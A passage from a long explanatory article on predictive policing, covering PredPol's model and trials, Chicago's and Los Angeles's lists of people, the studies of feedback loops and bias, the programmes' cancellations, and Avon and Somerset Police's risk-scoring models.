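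The idea also had good evidence behind it. Crime clusters in a small number of places, known as hot spots, and randomly spread patrols do little because most streets have little crime at any given time. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reviews several earlier experiments with hot spot patrols. In Philadelphia, researchers ranked 120 hot spots by three years of crime records, paired those next to each other in the ranking, and randomly picked one of each pair for foot patrols. New recruits walked the chosen areas 16 hours a day, five days a week, and those areas had 23% fewer crimes than the others. An earlier experiment by Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd aimed for three hours of patrol a day at small clusters of addresses. Officers struggled to meet that target, but crime and disorder still fell. Studies suggest that only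 some of the crime moves elsewhere.

Few departments can keep officers at hot spots for 16 hours a day, and Mohler and colleagues thought one or two hours was more realistic. They reasoned that the same hours would prevent more crime if a more accurate method chose the places daily. The earlier trials had not tested this, because they chose their hot spots at the start, based on past crime, and kept officers there.

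### How PredPol ranked the squares

The mathematician George Mohler and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded the company behind PredPol, the best-known place-based system. The Los Angeles police first used it in their Foothill division in 2011. Its model came from the study of earthquakes, where one shock temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. Burglaries and car thefts show a similar pattern, perhaps because thieves return to streets where stealing was easy.

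The software divided a police division into squares 150 metres on a side, about the size of a city block in Foothill. For each square it calculated

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the rate of crime in the square at time t, in crimes per day. The background rate, μ, reflects lasting features that make the place risky, such as a poorly lit car park. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the square, at times tᵢ, each of which adds a boost that fades. The number θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the boost fades.

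Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes per day, or about seven a year. Let θ be 0.2, so that five crimes set off one more on average, and let ω be 0.1 per day, so that the added risk from each crime halves about every week. Someone broke into a car there yesterday, there was a burglary ten days ago, and a thief stole a car two months ago. Yesterday's crime adds 0.2 × 0.1 × exp(−0.1), or 0.018. The burglary adds 0.007, and the car theft adds almost nothing. The total is about 0.045 crimes per day, more than double the background rate. If no more crimes occur there, it will drop to 0.033 in a week.

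A second square with a background rate of 0.05 and no crime for two months has a total of 0.05, so it ranks above the first square, which had a break-in yesterday. Neither square is likely to have a crime on a given shift. The first has about a 2% chance over the next 12 hours.

The software estimated μ, θ and ω from the previous 365 days of records. Starting from a guess at these values, it calculated, for each recorded crime, the probability that an earlier crime had triggered it and the probability that it belonged to the background. It then used those probabilities to improve the estimates, repeating both steps until the values settled. At 4 a.m. each day it refitted the model, ranked the squares and marked the top 20 for each division and shift. Supervisors printed the maps for roll call, and officers had instructions to "get in the box" whenever they had time.

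The algorithm's boxes moved less than the comparison to aftershocks suggests. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97% of them reappeared the next day, compared with 27% of the boxes that a human analyst chose, and 62% were still there after thirty days. Most of the algorithm's advantage may have come from keeping its boxes in the same places, since the analysts tended to follow the latest crimes.

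PredPol used only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, with no information about individuals. The trial in Los Angeles covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Police learn of most such crimes from victims rather than patrols, which limits the feedback loop that critics later feared.

### Two lists of people

Chicago's Strategic Subjects List ranked people by their risk of becoming homicide victims. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version, which the Illinois Institute of Technology built for the police. The model had two inputs, both counts of a person's links to homicide victims. A first-degree link was someone who had been arrested with the subject and later became a victim. A second-degree link was a later victim who had been arrested with one of the people arrested with the subject. The model counted links over five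 years and gave recent ones more weight, and each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. For some people the estimate was thousands of times the general public's risk. The designers considered estimates that high unstable, so they capped the scale at "500+".

Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to receive its 20 highest scorers and everyone at the cap. Headquarters changed the list using its own judgement and issued 426 names on 26 March 2013. About 96% were men, 77% were Black, and they had an average of 19 previous arrests. Social workers were originally meant to approach these people before violence reached them, according to Fortune (2016). But the police department classed them as "persons of interest", and the score did not distinguish dangerous people from those who were only in danger.

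Los Angeles used a checklist instead of a statistical model. Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, began in the city's Newton area in September 2011 with federal money. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, in which a doctor removes a tumour with little damage to the surrounding tissue. The police would remove violent repeat offenders from a neighbourhood without flooding it with officers. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the original points:

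| What the record contained | Points |
|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 5 |
| Any previous arrest with a handgun | 5 |
| Any violent crime | 5 |
| Each "quality police contact" in the past two years | 1 |

The 12 people with the most points in an area went on its list of "Chronic Offenders". Analysts could produce a bulletin on each person, with a photograph, address and arrest history. Officers might then send the person a letter, check for warrants or knock on the door. The approved bulletin warned that being on the list was not by itself grounds for a stop.

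This scoring gives some odd results. A gang member on probation with six recent contacts would score 16, while someone with a handgun arrest and a violent crime on record but no recent contacts would score 10. The written instructions did not define a "quality" contact, though staff told the Inspector General that it meant one involving a gun. A person could move up the list without committing another crime if officers wrote them up more often.

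### Forecasting crime and preventing it

Even if a model forecasts recorded crime better than an analyst does, crime may not fall when police act on the forecast. Saunders and colleagues give several reasons. A forecast can be too vague to act on, officers can ignore it, or their response can fail. As with the 30% gain promised for Michigan's prisons, a large relative improvement may also prevent very little. A model that identifies six future killers in a city instead of one is 500% better but still misses nearly all of them.

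In 2014 RAND published *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, by Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood. Most of the early evidence comes from this study, the work of Mohler's team and RAND's Chicago study. The three studies tested the two claims in different ways.

| Place and dates | Test of the forecast | Test of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, England, 2013 | Algorithm against an analyst | None |
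| Los Angeles, 2011–2013 | Algorithm against analysts | Patrols with the algorithm's map or an analyst's, chosen at random each day |
| Shreveport, 2012 | Check against the previous year's crimes | Districts with forecast maps against districts with ordinary hot-spot maps |
| Chicago, 2013–2014 | Count of homicide victims on the list | People on the list against similar people who were not |

### Los Angeles and Kent

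To compare forecasts fairly, Mohler and colleagues had to keep patrols from affecting the crime counts. In Kent, they withheld the maps from officers for the 58 days of the test. In the Southwest division, they scored the algorithm and the analyst each on days when officers carried the other's map. Each method marked 20 squares per shift in each district. The table shows the share of targeted crimes that fell inside those squares.

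| District | Algorithm | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The algorithm outperformed the analysts everywhere, by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.2. It was also quicker, since the Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours a day placing their boxes and the Kent analyst three or four. This is good evidence for the first claim. Still, the Southwest boxes caught 46 crimes over 117 days, or about one crime per shift for every hundred boxes. The trial also tested the algorithm only against analysts who used maps of the last three and seven days of crime. It left out a map of the whole past year, the obvious simpler competitor for a model whose boxes barely moved, though Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on historical data in which similar models beat long-term maps.

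The prevention trial, whose design was unusually careful for policing, ran for 510 days across three divisions. Each day, officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds.

The famous result is that patrols using the algorithm cut crime by 7.4%. That figure compares crime on algorithm days with an estimate of crime without patrols, rather than with crime on analyst days. Mohler and colleagues looked at how crime in a division varied with the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, every extra 1,000 minutes went with about one fewer crime. At the average level of patrol, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4% of the estimated 58.2 there would have been if nobody had patrolled the boxes. On analyst days, the estimated effect was about half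 as large and could have been due to chance.

The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions database nevertheless describes the 7.4% as a reduction compared with analyst-led patrols. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* listing rates the trial "Very Rigorous" and the strategy "Effective". The random assignment was rigorous, but the 7.4% does not come from it. Officers' maps were assigned at random, but the time they spent in the boxes depended on how busy they were. Officers have less free time on days with a lot of crime, so a low number of minutes could be a result of crime rather than a cause.

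That problem also affected analyst days, and the weaker relationship on those days is some evidence for the algorithm. But the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error.

In the published counts, Foothill recorded 346 crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest recorded 981 and 986 over 117 days of each, and North Hollywood averaged 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day. All three differences favour the algorithm, but they are tiny and compatible with either a small benefit or none.

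The 7.4% reduction is also hard to explain by crimes prevented inside the boxes alone. In Southwest, only 4.7% of crimes fell in the algorithm's boxes when officers were not using them, so even patrols that stopped all of those crimes would not have reduced the total by 7.4%. If the estimate is right, officers must also have deterred crime outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees a patrol car may lie low for hours, which is plausible, but the trial did not test this separately.

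Mohler and Brantingham disclosed that they had co-founded PredPol, and three of the other five authors sat on its board of advisers. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial. These ties are a reason to want an independent trial, particularly because the paper projected savings of $17.3 million a year for Los Angeles. That figure, too, compares the algorithm with no patrol. The equivalent projection for patrols using the analysts' maps was $8.2 million. The ties do not make the results wrong, and much of the criticism here rests on figures that the team published.

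Officers also seem to have spent more time in the predicted boxes during the trial than they did later. Their visits averaged 20 minutes during the trial, but in the January 2019 records that the Inspector General examined, 74% of visits to PredPol boxes lasted less than a minute, so most were probably officers driving past. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. The department's two systems for tracking time in the boxes recorded 3,877 and 901 hours for the same area in 2018. Because the records were so unreliable, the Inspector General could not determine whether PredPol reduced crime.

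### Shreveport

Shreveport's police built their own model and tested it from June to December 2012. They divided the city into squares 400 feet on a side and estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each over the next month. The inputs included recent property crime, crime in the same month a year earlier, vandalism, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and whether people on probation or parole lived in the square. Maps showed squares with a predicted chance of 40% to 60% in orange and squares above 60% in red.

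The police had checked the model against crimes from the second half of 2011. The orange and red squares together contained 48% of the targeted crimes, so the model ranked places usefully. But only about 25% of the highest-risk squares had a crime in a given month, far fewer than the model predicted.

For the trial, the police matched six districts into three pairs with similar crime and randomly chose one district in each pair to use the forecasts. All six could pay officers overtime for special operations against property crime. The forecast districts sent these officers to squares marked orange or red on the forecast map, and the other districts sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered. The trial therefore tested what forecasts added to ordinary hot-spot policing. RAND found no statistically significant difference in crime between the two groups.

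The trial found no statistically significant effect, but it covered only six districts for 29 weeks, so it is weak evidence that forecasts are useless. Because crime counts were low and erratic, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The districts using forecasts also never held the monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy, and the hours they spent on the programme fell by more than 60%.

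In one command, which covered two of the forecast districts, property crime fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts in the first four months. Its officers had patrol cars dedicated to the programme, questioned people they stopped about local thefts and followed up leads with detectives. Officers in the third forecast district worked differently, and property crime there did not change significantly. The 35% fall occurred in only part of the trial and disappeared when the effort declined. If it was real, the officers' tactics probably mattered more than the forecasts, which all three districts had.

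RAND doubted that police needed a forecast map rather than a conventional one. The predicted squares changed so little that analysts reran the model only once a month. According to a National Institute of Justice summary, RAND's researchers also suggested that future studies test how much the choice of map changes where officers go. The districts using forecasts spent 6% to 10% less than the others, but RAND could not confirm that the programme caused the saving.

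### Chicago

The Chicago police would not assign people to the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues looked for similar people who had been left off. Headquarters' changes and the district quotas had excluded many such people. The researchers built a weighted comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim. This group closely resembled the listed people in age, race and criminal history. They adjusted statistically for a remaining gap in risk scores and followed everyone for a year.

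The list predicted homicide victims better than chance but was still nearly useless for finding them. A person on it was about 230 times as likely to become a victim as a resident with no criminal record, but only three of the 426 people listed were among Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year.

The evaluation also found no evidence that the list protected anyone. Listed people were no less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. Homicides across the city fell after the list appeared, but Saunders and colleagues found similar drops when they repeated the test with made-up start dates as early as October 2012, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

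The only clear difference was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is based on nine arrests, against five in the comparison group, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from slightly above one to nearly seven. The police told the evaluators that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. That would explain the higher arrest rate without any increase in violence, but the records gave a date for only five of the nine shootings, so the evaluators could not rule out that the programme had backfired.

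Commanders had received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the department's crime-review meetings, and more than two-thirds did not mention the list. In most districts, officers responded by making more contact with the people on it. In just one of the 22 districts, a commander or deputy visited homes with a representative of a nonprofit that arranged services. Hollywood told ABC7 Chicago, citing a reviewer's remark about handing out such a list, that "no one should be surprised there wasn't a lot of results". The original plan to use social workers was hardly tried, so the evaluation could not test whether it would have worked better.

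Alderman Ariel Reboyras defended the list, telling the station that taking one person off the street probably prevented a lot of gun crime in that neighbourhood. But the evaluation found no significant rise in arrests overall, and police usually released the people they did arrest within hours or days. The department disputed RAND's findings in a lengthy statement, Fox News reported, and by then it had a much-revised model. The developers said that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a far more useful forecast, though gun violence is much more common than homicide, and the figure is evidence only of how well the model predicted. Chicago magazine pointed out that outsiders could not check such figures because the names were private and the department would not disclose the variables.

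The result for LASER in Los Angeles was more impressive but came from a less independent source. Justice & Security Strategies, the police department's research partner, helped design the programme, then evaluated it, and received about $413,000 under its contract. It reported that homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Violent crime there dropped by 19%, while 18 other areas saw no significant decrease. The fall in homicides was too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, but Newton had also introduced extra patrols in selected zones, so nobody can tell how much the list of offenders contributed. The Inspector General knew of no later study of the programme, which had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas by 2018.

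## Crime forecasting from 2016 to 2026: cancellations, bans and returns

Before 2016, researchers mostly tested whether crime forecasts were accurate and whether patrols that followed them prevented crime. After that, critics asked whether the police records behind the forecasts reflected crime or police habits, and what would happen when a system learned from records produced by patrols it had directed.

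### How a forecast can confirm itself

Checking police records requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. *To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, used a national health survey and a simulated population matching the residents of Oakland, California, to estimate how many people in each neighbourhood used illegal drugs. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but West Oakland and the streets around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

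Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey found that both groups used drugs at about the same rate. Lum and Isaac also ran a simulation that assumed officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra incidents back into the model. The predicted crime rate in the chosen squares then rose steadily compared with the rest of the city. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop could work but not how strong a real one would be.

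In a simplified example, two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance police have recorded 11 past incidents in one and 10 in the other. Every day, the forecast sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, where officers find and record one more. They would have found one in the other district too. After 30 days, the first district has 41 recorded incidents and the second still has 10. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 52% to 80%, although both still have the same amount of crime. The forecast also looks accurate, because officers found crime every day they followed it. If the patrol had alternated between the districts, the totals would be 26 and 25.

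*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied a less crude rule than always patrolling the district with the longer record. Each day the rule picks a district at random, with odds proportional to the records. The paper treated the records as coloured balls in an urn, one colour per district. Each day someone draws a ball, an officer visits that district, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. When the two districts have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the starting records. Starting from 11 records in the first district and 10 in the second, the first could plausibly end up with anywhere from about 30% to 70% of patrols. If crime rates differ even slightly, all the patrols eventually go to the district with more crime. This happens, for example, when an officer finds a crime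 on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other.

Real crime records also include what residents report, and those reports arrive wherever the patrol happens to be. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for this mixture. Let a and b be the crime rates of the two districts, with b the higher, and let w be the weight of the incidents that officers discover, so that reports have weight 1 − w. The share of patrols going to the lower-crime district, x, settles at the solution between 0 and 1 of

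w(b − a)x² − [w(b − a) + (1 − w)(a + b)]x + (1 − w)a = 0

Putting numbers into the formula gives the following results. The fair share is the one that matches the districts' crime.

| Crime rates | Weight of officers' discoveries | Fair share for the lower-crime district | Share it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 100% | 48% | 0% |
| 10% and 11% | 90% | 48% | 38% |
| 10% and 11% | 50% | 48% | 46% |
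| 10% and 20% | 90% | 33% | 9% |
| 10% and 20% | 50% | 33% | 27% |

Ensign and colleagues rightly stress that residents' reports weaken the feedback loop without removing it. But the distortion is severe only when most records come from patrols. When patrol records and residents' reports are evenly mixed, it is much milder than the word "runaway" implies, and even that result assumes that residents report crime at the rate it occurs.

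They also proposed filtering the data that goes into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the police discard 90% of the incidents officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other district. In simulations with the Oakland data, this brought PredPol's forecasts close to the correct split between the districts, though they remained noisy.

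### Reported crime and the Los Angeles arrests

PredPol responded that it had never forecast drug crime. A company representative told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that the company kept drug offences out of its data because police can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol mainly forecast crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft.

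Lum responded in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check on it. She added that other police records are uneven too, since some communities report more crime than others. Federal surveys show that fewer than half of crimes are reported to the police, and that Black, Latino and poorer victims have been more likely to report them than white and better-off victims, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). A model trained on such reports would therefore send extra patrols to poorer neighbourhoods even if crime were equal everywhere. But it would do so partly because people there had asked the police for help, which is a weaker ground for complaint than selective drug arrests.

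*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by PredPol founders Brantingham and Mohler with Valasik, analyzed the Los Angeles trial, which provided better data than a simulation. The trial had randomly assigned officers each day to use either the algorithm's map or an analyst's. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. In the areas marked on the map, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, but so did reported crime, and arrests per reported crime were the same or lower.

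This evidence comes from real patrols, but it supports only a narrow claim. Brantingham and colleagues compared the algorithm with human analysts, so if the analysts' maps already targeted some neighbourhoods unfairly, an equally unfair algorithm would pass the test. They had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. They also warned that pessimism about bias might be justified if a police force trained such a model on arrests or on offences that officers have discretion to pursue.

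A 2018 study led by a PredPol founder estimated that, had Indianapolis used the software, its Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much, according to The Markup (2021). The researchers found an adjustment that narrowed the gap but made the forecasts less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it or send the study to its police customers. Its chief executive said the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". That argument is fair if patrols mostly deter theft, but not if officers mostly stop young men on the street. The founders' model could not show which was the case, because it counted patrols without recording what the officers did.

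The feedback loop also depends on officers following the forecasts. The Markup compared arrest records from 11 departments with PredPol's predictions and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. In Los Angeles, most visits to the predicted areas lasted less than a minute. The loop was probably a real design flaw that seldom took effect.

Operation LASER, the Los Angeles programme that ranked people, was more exposed to a feedback loop because its checklist gave points for contact with the police, and a higher score made further contact more likely. Several people on the list had between 20 and 45 points for police contact, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General.

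### Los Angeles ends both programmes

MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* says that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, published a critical report on the LAPD's forecasting in May 2018 and asked the inspector general to investigate. The Police Commission, the department's civilian overseer, ordered the review that August. That month, the department also stopped using LASER's list of "Chronic Offenders", but the public learned of this only when the review was published in March 2019.

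The inspector general found that the police areas ran the list very differently. Of the eight areas the reviewers visited, two did not use the points, and three had listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. The database held 637 people, of whom 112 had no points, apparently because officers had simply recommended them. Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime.

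The review gave less support to the charge that the list singled out one ethnic group. About 53% of the people actively listed were Latino, 31% were Black and 15% were white, compared with 49%, 34% and 12% of those arrested for serious violence. Police decide whom to arrest, so the comparison shows only that the list was no more skewed than the department's other work. The records also suggest that the list affected people's lives less than campaigners feared. When officers went looking for a listed person, they failed to find them about 70% of the time.

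The inspector general recommended reforms including written rules, a way for people to find out they were on the list, and a right of appeal. The department had begun drafting a version along these lines. But at a commission meeting in April 2019 members questioned whether the programmes worked, and the next day Chief Michel Moore ended LASER. *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) quotes a police spokesman as saying of the data, "It was inconsistent." Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith gave another reason, that the programmes had "eroded public trust".

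PredPol lasted another year. In October 2019, the coalition organised a letter, signed by 450 academics, that rejected the thinking behind the algorithm. Moore's memo of 15 April 2020 ended the software's use at once and blamed the pandemic's effect on the city's budget, BuzzFeed News reported. The department gave up its best-known forecasting tool without conceding any of the criticisms, though Hamid Khan of the coalition said the campaign had forced the decision. The budget explanation is a little odd, because the inspector general had noted a year earlier that PredPol supplied the software free. The memo could still be accurate, because the company may have been about to charge for it, and officers' time and the linked computer systems also cost money.

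### Chicago, Pasco County, Pittsburgh and Santa Cruz

Chicago's list of people at risk of violence started with 426 names and kept growing after a 2016 RAND evaluation found no sign that it protected anyone. It eventually covered more than 400,000 people, according to *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* (Thomas, 2024). The Chicago Sun-Times obtained the database in 2017 and reported that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no violent record. Lum and Isaac describe how, in late 2013, a police commander came to warn Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, not to commit further crimes. The police department dropped the list in 2019 after an inspector general also questioned whether it worked.

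In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office made its own list of likely offenders and sent deputies to check on them more than 12,500 times, the Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020. At least one in ten people on the list was a child. Many of these children had only one or two previous arrests, yet deputies checked on them thousands of times. Visits this frequent can create a feedback loop even without software, because each one gives deputies another chance to find something to record.

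Pittsburgh's police worked with Carnegie Mellon University on a model that predicted where serious violence would occur. In 2020 Mayor Bill Peduto ended the programme, citing the risk of racial bias. Later that year, the researchers published the results of a controlled experiment in the city. Patrols had reduced serious violence at the predicted places by about a quarter, with no sign of excess arrests of minority residents. Foot patrols accounted for the reduction, so officers might have achieved much of it with an ordinary map of violent places. Even so, the programme had better evidence behind it than PredPol ever had.

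KQED noted that Santa Cruz, California, had also been a PredPol customer. In June 2020, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing when its council voted for the measure. The stated concern was again racial bias.

Los Angeles cited poor data and then a shortage of money for its cancellations. A later police chief could solve both problems and buy similar software, but a ban like the one in Santa Cruz binds future chiefs until the council repeals it.

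### Reading PredPol's predictions

Outsiders argued about PredPol for a decade without seeing its predictions. Then reporters at Gizmodo, a technology news site, found millions of them on an unsecured server that was linked from a page on the Los Angeles police website. The Markup analysed 5.9 million predictions made between 2018 and 2021 for 38 American cities and counties.

PredPol's software concentrated its predictions on neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. In 20 of the 38 places analysed, most white residents lived in areas that it targeted less than the median area, or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four places. In some places, every public housing project was in an area that it targeted more than the median. The analysis compares predictions with where people live, not with where crime occurs, so it cannot separate biased records from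 real differences in victimisation. It does weaken PredPol's claim that leaving race out of the data "eliminates the possibility" of civil rights violations.

The Markup could not judge accuracy in most places because a patrol can prevent the crime that the software forecast, and the reporters did not know which boxes officers had visited. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough data on patrols. Its officers had entered 129 of the 23,760 boxes that the software marked between February and December 2018. For *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), the reporters removed those 129 boxes and checked whether a crime of the predicted type had occurred in each of the others during the predicted shift. They enlarged the boxes slightly to allow for imprecise addresses.

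| | Predictions | Predictions that matched a crime | Crimes reported | Crimes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and serious assault | 5,722 | 32 (0.6%) | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | about 10,100 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 |
| All forecast crimes | 23,631 | fewer than 100 | 336 | 34 |

The Markup's conclusion that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map" is too harsh about violent crime. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the boxes for robbery and serious assault covered about 2% of the city at any moment, yet 14% of those crimes occurred inside them, roughly seven times the share expected with random boxes. For burglary, the boxes covered about 3% of the city and 7% of the crimes occurred inside them. These ratios are rough because they rest on 20 crimes and 8 crimes, respectively.

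The low success rates are to be expected when a system marks 80 boxes a day in a city where the police record about one relevant crime a day, but they are still a serious practical objection. An officer who visited a thousand boxes to prevent robbery or assault would be in the right place about six times. PredPol itself warned the police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not be very effective where there was little crime. Elgin's police chief wrote in a 2019 thesis that officers there thought their own experience led them to much the same places.

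Plainfield's police paid $20,500 for the first year of the software and $15,500 for an extension. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he did not believe the department had used it often, "if at all". The company's website nevertheless quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes.

### After PredPol

PredPol, which had begun to sell products other than crime predictions, renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. In 2022 it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service. Only the most expensive included automatic guidance on where to patrol. The city bought the cheapest, which included no predictions.

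Geolitica announced no closure on its website, but it was due to stop operating at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter and best known for microphones that detect gunfire, hired its engineers and took over its customers. SoundThinking's chief executive told investors in August 2023 that the company would move those customers to its own "patrol management" product, according to Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023). SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code. It already owned a rival forecasting system, HunchLab, which it had bought in 2018.

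Crime forecasting has partly returned. The most heavily criticised algorithm is gone, but the same engineers now work for a company that tells many of the same police departments where to send their officers. The product's new name does not refer to prediction, which makes it harder for a city council to notice that a ban might apply.

Some researchers want to keep the forecasts but change who responds to them. In Newark, New Jersey, analysts used risk terrain modelling, which matches crime records with land use, and found that many serious assaults happened on vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into lit green spaces.

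### Bristol's risk scores

Kent Police, the first British force to test PredPol, cancelled its contract around 2018, although the algorithm had forecast crime better than the force's own analyst in 2013. The force said it had been "challenging" to show that the software reduced crime, according to Wilding and Burgess (2026), in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*. Their investigation, for the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the magazine WIRED, is mainly about a much more extensive experiment in south-west England.

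In 2014 Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol, had a shrinking budget and a suspended chief constable, and an official report had criticised the force for failing to follow procedures to protect some victims of domestic abuse. Its head of performance said predictive analytics was the solution. Meanwhile Gary Davies, a former police officer who ran family services at Bristol City Council, wanted to find families in trouble before they reached a crisis. A school might know that a child was missing lessons, and the police might know that the child had just seen violence at home, but nobody saw both records.

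Police and council staff moved into the same building in 2015 and launched the Think Family Database a year later. It came to hold records on almost half a million people, including police intelligence, mental health records, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. The team relied on "legal gateways", which let public bodies share data to meet duties such as protecting children, and did not ask for consent. Davies argued that asking would have misled people, because the authorities had to keep the records whatever the answer.

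Over the following years, the police built at least 23 models, including some to predict who would commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. One data scientist described tipping all the data into a bucket to produce "a lovely risk score for everybody". An Offender Management App was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people.

Two of the models scored children for the Think Family Database. One scored children on their resemblance to 1,000 known victims of sexual exploitation, whose anonymised records came from the charity Barnardo's. It raised a child's score for persistent absence from school, mental health concerns, or links to people whom the authorities considered vulnerable or dangerous. The other, which the council says dates from 2019, covered criminal exploitation, such as gangs using children to carry drugs. Its inputs included rent arrears and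 free school meals. Researchers at Cardiff University had warned in 2018 that such variables could be proxies for poverty.

At first the scores were roughly right but not very useful. Davies said most of the children at the top of the list already had a social worker. The police then decided to score children across the whole force area, which covers five councils, but talks on obtaining the other councils' data stalled. They rebuilt the models using only police data, because it was the only data they had for everyone. The new models still used crime records but no longer included school, housing or health records.

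Staff in Bristol soon noticed problems. One wrote in an email that recent victims of sexual offences scored below people who had committed burglaries, and others said that girls they knew to be at risk did not appear at all. One employee spent hours checking a list of 30 names and gradually gave up. By June 2023 the council had stopped using both models, which staff called "not fit for operational use".

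The score was no longer valid because what it measured had changed from a child's circumstances to the child's history with the police, though its name stayed the same. Many exploited children have never met the police, so they leave little trace in police records. Nobody seems to have tested whether the score still worked before social workers began to act on their own doubts about it.

Social Finance, a nonprofit that two councils hired to review the project in 2023, tried to test the models but couldn't because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police appear to have recorded why they stopped using the scores. A family would therefore have no records to show how a score had affected them. Davies thinks the effect was minimal, because his staff "didn't understand it and they didn't value it". Debbie Watson, a professor at the University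 of Bristol who has studied the project since 2022, believes that it seriously affected some young people, but neither she nor Davies has the records to prove their view.

Social Finance found that the database helped child protection staff even without the scores and could lead to quicker responses. This supports the original idea of giving social workers a full view of a case, and suggests that prediction was the least useful part.

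The main complaint was about public trust rather than the legal basis for sharing the data. In 2021 reviewers from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, pointed out that the project had used its legal powers to collect sensitive data without first winning residents' trust, and warned that "legality is not the same as legitimacy". The force's own ethics committee had said in 2016 that the public must be told how and why the force was doing this work. Bristol residents who did engage told Davies's team that they did not mind the authorities using their data to support them, but did not want it used against them. That is difficult to guarantee when police and social workers share a database.

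### The models still running

Avon and Somerset gave the reporters more than 36,000 performance figures for 13 models used between 2017 and 2024. Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, reviewed the figures and judged that most of the models had low precision. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people flagged by the burglary model went on to offend. The force replied that it had never deployed that model and that an automated audit had kept running. Since burglary is rare, low precision does not prove that the model was badly built. Eticas's other objections are harder to answer. Some models' performance changed sharply from one period to another, and the force compared average scores for white people and people of colour without testing whether the models made more errors for either group.

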